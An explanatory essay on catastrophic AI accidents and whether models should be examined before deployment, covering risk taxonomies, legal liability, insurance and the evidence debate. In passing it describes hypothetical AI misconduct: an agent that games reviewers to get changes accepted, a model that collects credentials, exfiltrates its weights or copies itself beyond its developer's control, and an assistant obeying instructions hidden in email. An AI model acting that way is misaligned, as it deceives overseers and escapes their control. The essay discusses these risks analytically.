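# Catastrophic AI accidents and the case for scrutiny before deployment

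## What is a catastrophic AI accident, and what is scrutiny before deployment?

A catastrophic AI accident occurs when an artificial intelligence system causes very large harm, though neither the company that built it nor the person using it intended any harm. Scrutiny before deployment means examining an AI model and its safeguards before anyone puts the model to use. Some researchers, developers and legislators want such scrutiny because they expect certain accidents to be too large, or too hard to reverse, for the usual approach of releasing a product and fixing it when something goes wrong. Critics doubt the evidence for these dangers and doubt that current tests could find them. The debate is mostly about large general-purpose models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. Companies increasingly run these models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, writing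 and running code, searching files and operating other software.

### From a faulty change to a cloud outage

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) sketched how an accident might unfold inside Google.

1. An engineer sets a coding agent to work close to Google's live systems and gives it privileges over access controls.
2. The agent changes some code, along with settings that route traffic or cap the number of requests a service accepts. The new settings make an outage much more likely. The change comes with a plausible summary and passes the automated checks.
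3. A human reviewer approves it without noticing the problem.
4. Traffic varies as it does on any other day, and under the new settings an ordinary swing sets off a failure that spreads through Google Cloud, the company's service for renting out computing power.
5. Payment processors, airlines and healthcare systems that depend on Google Cloud go down, with large economic losses.

Barrett and colleagues list the ability to write and modify code as the only capability the agent needs in this case, and they rate the case moderately plausible where a company adds no further defences. Human developers have made the same kind of error. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

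In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, usually applies the term to a model's capabilities, which here would mean the agent's ability to rewrite live settings. Other engineers place the hazard later in the chain of events. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangers in complex systems, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains. By that definition, the hazard is the bad configuration that sits in place until traffic swings. An examiner using the first definition would look at what the agent can do, while one using the second would ask what condition Google's systems must never be in. Risk differs from hazard under either definition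 because it also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, a distinction that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds AI writers often blur.

An accident pathway is the chain of events from hazard to harm, and a barrier is anything that can stop that chain partway. In this case, Google runs automated checks and has a person read each change, and it could also have limited the agent's privileges. The outage happens because each of these barriers fails or is missing.

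A threat model is a specific account of what could go wrong, through which steps, in which setting and with what result. The five steps above are a short example. Engineers from other fields may find the term odd here, since the example involves no attacker and safety engineers often reserve the term for deliberate adversaries. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for separating safety from security in Chinese technical writing, lists threat modelling under security, with attack trees and penetration testing, and hazard analysis under safety. Chin prefers "risk pathway modeling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. AI researchers use the term more broadly. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) applies it to both fields and describes safety's threat model as largely non-adversarial. The STPA analysis likewise starts from a threat model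 to draw up its list of hazards, the first of which is an agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. One argument for the wider usage is that a model pursuing its own aims behaves somewhat like an adversary, even with no human attacker behind it.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by faking a voice to trick someone out of a password. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

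Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both labels focus too narrowly on the last link in the causal chain, because a technology can also do damage by changing the situation in which people make decisions. They called this structural risk. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, its interlocking schedules pushed governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missile submarines, both might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system took part. To recognise a structural risk, they imagine one person or firm behaving better. A more careful engineer would have made an accident much less likely, but a structural risk would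 stay about the same.

Structural harm is also unintended, and an accident can have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. An examiner who looked only at the vision system might well have approved the car.

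The Uber engineers' choice is also relevant to a complaint about the word "accident". In the comments under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader took the post to mean that many of the feared disasters would be negligent, and so between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that people do assign blame for accidents involving products, since they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible. He granted that in other contexts "accident" does suggest that nobody was at fault. His point seems right for a company selling or using an AI model, because calling a harm unintended leaves open whether somebody was careless.

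Shah also led a finer division of dangers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups dangers into four areas by the defences they call for. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no change to one person or system would have prevented the harm.

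Accidents in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense therefore fall into two of DeepMind's areas, mistakes and misalignment. The border between them depends on what it means for a model to "know" something, which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. A model knows the reason for its harmful output if that reason lies in the model or its training, so that researchers could in principle detect it in the model's internal activity, even if the model cannot put it into words. If the reason lies outside, the harm is a mistake. Their example is a system that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

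The cloud outage could be the result of a mistake or of misalignment. It would be a mistake if the agent had no information about how Google's traffic varies and misjudged the settings. It would be misalignment if the developer had rewarded the agent in training for every change that reached the live system, and the agent had learned to get changes accepted instead of writing good code, taking shortcuts wherever reviewers were unlikely to notice. Shah and colleagues use a model of this sort as an example of misalignment. The airline would lose its bookings in both cases. The misaligned agent acts with a purpose, but the outage is still an accident, because the definition depends on what people intended, and neither the developer nor the engineer wanted the agent to pursue that aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise places loss of control under "malfunctions", together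 with invented facts and flawed code.

The barriers, however, have to differ. A reviewer looking for honest errors is a reasonable defence against the first agent but a weaker one against the second, which has learned what reviewers overlook.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind's areas overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They also leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes far less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Barrett and colleagues are less confident. They think mundane unreliability could cause severe harm without misalignment, and the outage is one of their examples.

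### How large is catastrophic?

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the most definite measure, a Californian law on the most advanced models. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These figures are a matter of choice, and an earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the number of people at 100. The law also limits the term to certain kinds of event: expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The Google outage, in which a reviewer approved the change, would probably not qualify however much damage it caused.

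Shah and colleagues declined to set a numerical threshold for severe harm. They consider a self-driving car crash too small to count, because fatal crashes already happen regularly, while the permanent destruction of humanity obviously counts. They leave everything in between for society to judge. That is defensible for a research plan, but it left Barrett and colleagues without a definition when they reviewed DeepMind's claim that a particular model could not cause severe harm. They had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

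Chin sets a much higher threshold, such as several million deaths (tens of thousands of times the Californian figure) or severe disruption of the global order. Chin treats existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an existential outcome by the permanence of the damage, since even a widespread catastrophe may leave enough people, knowledge, infrastructure and working institutions for a recovery. Extinction is the clearest existential outcome. Another candidate is permanent loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no way of regaining it.

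An accident that does little harm at first can be harder to undo than one that does a lot. Google's engineers could presumably restore the old settings after an outage, and the economy would absorb even a loss of several billion dollars. But if a model copied itself onto computers beyond its developer's reach, it might hurt nobody at first and still leave no clear way to get it back. Counting deaths and dollars captures the outage better than the model's escape, although the escape may be the stronger reason for scrutiny before deployment.

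### Training, internal deployment and external release

A developer first trains a model by adjusting it using data and practice at tasks. Internal deployment then begins when the company's own staff use the model for work such as programming or AI research, often before any public release. External release makes the model available to customers, the public or other organisations. A company can release a system in steps, moving to riskier settings only as it finds and fixes problems, as the makers of self-driving cars have done.

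"Before deployment" can mean before a company uses a model internally or before it makes the model available to a third party. SB 53 defines deployment in the second sense and handles internal use through separate provisions. But the Google outage involves only internal deployment, and the airlines and hospitals that lose service may never have had access to the agent that caused it.

Even "internal deployment" can be vague. DeepMind's argument for its model covered internal deployment, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether that meant within the laboratory or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search, Gmail and Maps. If it meant all of Google, a fault could reach billions of people instead of staying within a research team.

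Some dangers arise before deployment. Examining a model requires running it, and Barrett and colleagues describe a test in which a researcher mistakenly gives an agent a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects credentials, sends them out and establishes itself beyond the company's oversight. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to acquire resources or protect itself late in training, when it practises acting on its own and is rewarded for success.

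### Who does the examining

Developers do much of the scrutiny before deployment themselves. They give a model tasks that stand in for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and they have a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to get past the safeguards. No one has better access to the model than its developers, but they also have an interest in the results and tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe.

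Outside evaluators have less of that problem. They may test the model directly or review the developer's reasoning. Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's published safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with the company and saw none of the engineering documents that would normally accompany a safety case. They still found serious gaps, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had filled some of them privately.

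An audit, in the narrower sense, checks whether a developer did what it had committed to do. The earlier draft of SB 53 would have had auditors check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, that date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. A developer could pass such an audit with a dangerous model if its protocol didn't require the test that would have revealed the danger.

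In the strictest form of scrutiny, an authority must approve a model before the company may deploy it, as medicines regulators do with new drugs. SB 53 does not require approval, but a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, and of any role outsiders played in them, by the time it deploys a new model. An authority with the power to refuse deployment would still need evidence from the developer's tests, outside evaluators or the authority's own examiners.

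## Why check before release instead of paying for harm afterwards?

Most companies can sell a product without asking permission. If the product injures someone, the victim can sue for compensation under tort law, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to take care beforehand. Anyone who wants AI to be scrutinized before deployment has to show why the threat of a lawsuit is not enough.

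### Liability compared with regulation

The usual way to compare checking before release with paying for harm afterwards comes from Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a working paper that a law journal published in 1984. Shavell, a Harvard economist, considered who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

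Injurers usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell asks how much an authority could know about the chance that a particular tree in his backyard will fall on his neighbour's garage. A regulator who cannot see each party's circumstances has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safe ones and too lax for the dangerous ones. Liability leaves the decision with the tree's owner. An AI developer likewise knows more about its own model than any government does, but its advantage is smaller than the tree owner's, since developers often learn what a model can do only after people have used it for a while. Shavell also considers the case in which a regulator knows something about the danger that the injurers don't. Injurers who underestimate the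 danger then take even less care than their limited liability would lead them to take.

Lawsuits work badly when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, when the harm appears years later, or when it is spread so widely that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. A cloud outage caused by a coding agent would probably leave records that point to the company responsible, but a failure involving agents from several companies might not. The standard remedy, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains, is for courts to raise damages to make up for the missed cases, for example by doubling them if injurers pay in only half of the cases in which they should. This works only if the injurer can afford the larger sum.

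Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to check everyone all the time. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that tort law is the more effective tool for very improbable events. This is a difficulty for advocates of scrutiny, because they expect catastrophic AI accidents to be rare. They have to answer that liability stops working when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

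Shavell thought that societies had divided the work between courts and regulators in a broadly sensible way. Courts mostly handle everyday accidents, and regulators directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. He also found that a minimum standard combined with liability often does better than either alone. In one of his numerical examples, the harm a party might cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. If each party has $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best minimum standard requires $70 of spending on care, and most parties spend more than that because they fear a lawsuit. If each has $60,000 and victims sue half of the time, the parties stand to pay less for the harm they cause, so the best standard rises to $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

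### When the loss is larger than the firm

Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability for an accident just like a $30,000 one. He imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility might build the plant when it shouldn't, and might also spend too little on making it safe.

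Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* the loss if the accident happens, and *W* the firm's assets. Society does best when the firm chooses the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p(x)* × *L*.

Assume strict liability, under which the firm must pay for any accident it causes, careless or not. The firm then minimises

*x* + *p(x)* × min(*L*, *W*),

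where min(*L*, *W*) is the smaller of the loss and the firm's assets. If the firm can cover the loss, the two expressions are identical and it takes the right amount of care. If the loss is ten times its assets, it will stop spending on care at the point where one more dollar would prevent ten dollars of expected loss. A chance of escaping the lawsuit weakens the incentive further, because the firm multiplies its expected payment by the probability that victims sue.

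Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $1 billion to society (0.001 × $1 trillion), five times its cost. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose only $100 billion, so the measure is worth $100 million to it (0.001 × $100 billion). It would need $200 billion in assets to break even. The developer therefore declines the measure, even if nobody at the company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

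The result is less bleak under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Suppose the measure lowers the chance of the accident from 0.3% to 0.2%, and a court would consider a firm without it negligent. By buying the measure, the firm escapes liability and saves $300 million in expected payments instead of $100 million. Shavell noted this stronger incentive. But the court has to work out what a careful developer would have done, which will be hard while engineers in the field still disagree about it, and the victims have to prove that this developer did less. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his law review article, lists the need to prove negligence as one of two main failings of current American law.

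In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, Ramseyer argues that this incentive contributed to the Fukushima disaster. Massive earthquakes and tsunamis strike that coast every century, and he thinks Tokyo Electric built its reactors there as it did because it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown. Ramseyer is inferring the company's motive, but there was a real limit on what it could pay.

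The argument fits some AI companies better than others. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which of them could survive a $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and smaller developers probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. His figures date from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. Both companies have grown a great deal since, so they could probably raise $20 billion now.

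The limited-assets argument is therefore weak for the smaller events that count as catastrophic. The largest developers could easily pay for $1 billion in property damage, which is California's threshold. The argument remains strong for losses in the trillions. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any company could pay. A company's market value may also overstate what victims could collect, because it depends on future profits that a catastrophe might wipe out.

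Companies that could pay for the harm they cause may still take too little care. Trout points to a race for market share, safety research that partly benefits competitors, and overconfident founders. He thinks distortions like these matter more than inability to pay. Some of them are reasons for scrutiny before release even when a company could cover the damage.

### Could better liability rules solve the problem?

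Some legal scholars would rather reform liability law than rely on regulators. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main policy problem, that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost. Harvard Law School's talk announcement, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists the parts of his plan: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that no insurer can cover.

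Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but it doesn't help when the loss is more than the firm can pay. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that it could also greatly increase what the people it protects pay to insure themselves against injury, and that the gain in safety might not be worth the extra cost.

Insurance can help because an insurer pays what the developer cannot, and charges more if the developer is careless. But developers have little reason to buy enough of it voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. This is the case for making insurance compulsory. Insurers have limits too. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists classical criteria for insurability, including a probability that the insurer can assess and a maximum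 loss that isn't too large. According to Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, commercial cover for a single firm reaches $20 billion at most, and the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers is around $1.1 trillion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the limit of the private market in the low tens of billions of dollars, and regards the collapse of critical infrastructure as almost uninsurable. In the invented example, $20 billion of cover would raise the value of the safety measure to the developer from $100 million to $120 million, and the developer would still decline it.

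Insurance can even make accidents more likely. Shavell observed that a utility with a policy has less reason to train its nuclear operators well if the insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. An AI insurer would face the same problem, so it would need to examine a developer's models and safeguards before setting a price. Trout wants lawmakers to require cover for catastrophic risks in a way that encourages a few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. That insurer would itself scrutinise models before deployment, with its own money at stake.

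In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages, which exceed the harm a victim suffered, to address uninsurable losses. Courts could never enforce liability for these losses after a catastrophe, so Weil would impose it earlier. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the developer would pay for both the harm done and the risk it took.

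The extra damages needed in each small case depend on how often small accidents happen relative to huge ones. In the invented example, the developer has $100 billion and would leave $900 billion of a $1 trillion loss unpaid. If 100 small accidents of the same kind happen for every huge one, courts could make the developer face the missing $900 billion by adding $9 billion to the damages in each small case. If only 10 happen, courts would have to add $90 billion each time, nearly everything the developer owns. If no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, courts have no case in which to award the extra damages. Writing for LawAI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

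Weil also worries that developers would concentrate on eliminating the small accidents that warn of a larger risk. They might fix whatever visible failure led to the last lawsuit and leave the larger risk as it was. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. This restriction seems right, though a court would have to decide which technical measures reduce the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

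Two other proposals spread the cost differently. A scheme described on Oxford Law Blogs would make all frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers compulsory fees based on risk. The fee gets around the limit on assets, because a firm that could never pay for a disaster may easily be able to pay for a small chance of one. In the invented example, buying the safety measure would cut a full-price fee by $1 billion, so the developer would buy it. But the government would need to estimate the risk before any accident. Trout would have it survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Their estimates would be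 better if someone had examined the model first.

Weil's plan would probably give developers better incentives to prevent moderate accidents, and large ones that resemble more frequent small ones. It would not help much with a sudden loss in the trillions, or with a disaster that leaves no working courts.

### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

Even a company with unlimited assets can only compensate victims, and money cannot remedy some harms. This is a separate reason to check before release. Economists first developed this argument about land.

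*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A landowner who leaves it alone can still build next year, but one who builds cannot get the wilderness back. If the owner might learn more about what the wilderness is worth by waiting, then waiting has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, and it exists even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

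Another invented example applies the idea to an AI model. Releasing it now would bring $3 billion in benefits, but there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that would cause $200 billion in permanent damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so immediate release has an expected net benefit of $1 billion. Now suppose that three months of testing would reveal for certain whether the flaw exists, but the delay would reduce the benefits by $500 million. The company would then release the model in 99 cases out of 100 and gain $2.5 billion each time, for an average of almost $2.5 billion. Testing first is better by almost $1.5 billion, even though immediate release also has a positive expected value. If the company could immediately undo all the damage after release, it would have no reason to wait.

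Waiting is useful only if someone learns something during the wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. AI companies, however, learn a great deal from deployment itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. If the company in the example learned nothing during a three-month delay, its expected net benefit would be $500 million instead of $1 billion.

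The case for testing a model and releasing it in steps is much stronger than the case for delay alone. Releasing in steps lets a company learn from a small group of users while it can still withdraw the model. But this approach won't work if the first few uses could cause the harm, or if the model could copy itself out of the company's reach.

### A test for when scrutiny is worth its cost

Four quantities determine how much scrutiny before release is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe if nobody examines it, and *L* the loss if nobody corrects anything. Let *r* be the share of that loss that people could avert by correcting the problem after release, for example by switching the model off. The expected loss without scrutiny is then

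*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

Let *q* be the chance that scrutiny would prevent the catastrophe. With scrutiny, the expected loss falls to

*p* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

The difference between the two is what society gains, so scrutiny is worth its cost *D* when

*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *D*.

The cost *D* includes the testing, the delay and the benefits that people lose when examiners hold back a safe model. The $200 million measure fits the formula if it is a programme of tests. With a 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a 20% chance that the tests would prevent it and no way to avert the loss after release, the programme is worth $1 billion. If engineers could avert 80% of the loss after release, the programme would be worth $200 million and break even. If they could avert 90%, it would be worth $100 million, and the company would do better to release the model and fix it later.

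People can disagree about any of the four quantities in the formula. Someone may reject scrutiny because they think the danger is remote, tests don't work, engineers can fix most problems afterwards, or delay is expensive, and each objection calls for different evidence. The size of *p* is the most bitterly disputed, and all four quantities vary from one accident pathway to another.

The simple formula can mislead. The quantity *q* should include only what scrutiny adds to the care a developer would take anyway, partly for fear of lawsuits. The formula also assumes that the catastrophes examiners prevent are as hard to correct as those they miss. If examiners mostly catch obvious faults that engineers would have fixed within an hour, the formula overstates the value of scrutiny. Nobody can put a sensible dollar figure on human extinction. With a large enough *L*, even a tiny probability would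 justify almost any cost, so for the worst outcomes the result depends heavily on how much one trusts the estimates of *p* and *q*.

### Why frontier models might need special treatment

The arguments so far could apply to a nuclear plant or a chemical works. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave reasons specific to frontier models, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They thought regulating only sensitive uses, such as policing or power grids, would miss some of the gravest risks, because danger can arise while a company is developing a model and can spread through any of its uses.

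The first argument is that a model may have capabilities nobody expected. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, seemed to appear suddenly. Some researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, but the argument doesn't depend on the jumps, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and its abilities can grow after release. Users found that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and developers gave models search engines and other tools. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

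This still holds in 2026. Developers look for dangerous abilities more systematically than they did in 2023, but they now also release models as agents with many more tools, which gives abilities more ways to grow after testing. Hidden abilities are a reason to check models before release, but they also lower *q*, the chance that checking will help.

Anderljung and colleagues were also concerned that developers struggle to make a deployed model safe. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want a model to do, or ensure that it does it. Much of the discussion is about misuse, such as users talking a model out of its restrictions, but some of it applies to accidents. An assistant that reads email might follow instructions hidden in a message and send out its user's private data. A model can also cause harm without an attacker, by misunderstanding its task. This problem also remains in 2026,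 since methods for aligning and monitoring models are still imperfect.

Their remaining concern was proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost much less, so far more people could use a dangerous model than could build one. Meta shared LLaMA only with approved researchers, but within a week it was on several public websites. DeepMind matched GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it, and an open copy of DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 took about two years to appear.

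In 2026 this claim holds fully for models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are some months behind the leading closed models. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies or make their owners install a fix, so *r* falls sharply on the day of release. The claim holds only partly for a model that stays on its developer's own computers. The developer can restrict or withdraw that model as long as it controls the weights, but someone could steal them before any public release, and competitors may build something similar within a year or two.

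## Is there enough evidence of danger to justify acting in advance?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the likelihood of one from past records. Sceptics conclude that governments have no good grounds for holding back the release of models. Supporters of scrutiny reply that such records would exist only after a disaster, and that well-chosen rules could produce better evidence before then.

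### Estimating the chance of something without precedent

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the sceptical argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, but that is accurate enough to set premiums. There are no similar events to count for human extinction through AI. A forecaster can also calculate from theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones nobody has seen, because impacts are purely physical. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

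The remaining evidence is personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero, and few people changed their minds. Estimates were no closer in autumn 2026. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that "not unreasonable".

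Forecasters' track records don't show whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that he gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. He is therefore wrong on about one event in 100 and loses roughly 0.01 points each time under a common scoring rule, an average of about 0.0001 points per forecast. Luck moves the scores by far more than that, so it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart, even though the second might put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%.

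The 100 million figure depends on the mix of events. If the second forecaster predicted 1,000 events that each had a one-in-a-million chance, they would expect about ten to happen and almost certainly see none. But nobody has 1,000 potential AI catastrophes to score, so the objection holds for extinction. It is weaker for smaller accidents, because faulty software updates have caused large outages before, and engineers can learn something from them about how a coding agent is likely to fail.

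The lack of a record of catastrophic AI accidents is not evidence of safety. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that an estimate based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would apply only to today's technology. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be so unsure about the risk and still write that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is a stronger objection to a ban than to a requirement to run tests and report the results.

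### Resilience and the cost of holding models back

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

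"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's risks are too hard to identify before deployment, and recommends investing instead in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience measures include early warning systems, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences where damage would occur. A government that relies on keeping dangerous models out of circulation has a single point of failure, because one leak of a model's weights could defeat the whole policy.

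Kapoor and Narayanan add a warning from the history of encryption in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary evaluations before deployment a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They object mainly to licensing and to restrictions on what companies may publish.

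Resilience works well against harm that a society can absorb. A hospital with a working backup, for example, can survive a cloud outage whether a person or an AI agent caused it. But resilience offers little protection against permanent loss of control, because recovery may be impossible. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, so most of the necessary defences don't exist yet.

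Delaying deployment also does harm. If a model would help doctors diagnose illness, some patients will go without that help while examiners hold the model back. Security teams lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody has a reliable figure for these losses.

False alarms add to the cost, and they can easily outnumber correct alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a flaw that would cause $200 billion in damage. Tests catch 90% of flawed models but also flag 5% of safe ones, and each false alarm costs $500 million in lost benefits. Testing 1,000 models would prevent $180 billion of damage on average and raise about 50 false alarms, which would cost $25 billion. But if only one model in 10,000 is flawed, preventing the same damage takes about 500 false alarms and costs $250 billion. Testing is worthwhile in the first case but not in the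 second, and the tournament's estimates of the danger differed by more than this factor of ten. Examiners could make the result depend less on the estimate by clearing safe models faster. If each false alarm cost $50 million, testing would be worthwhile in both cases.

### The demand for evidence in the SB 1047 debate

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", though he agreed that the state should not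 wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

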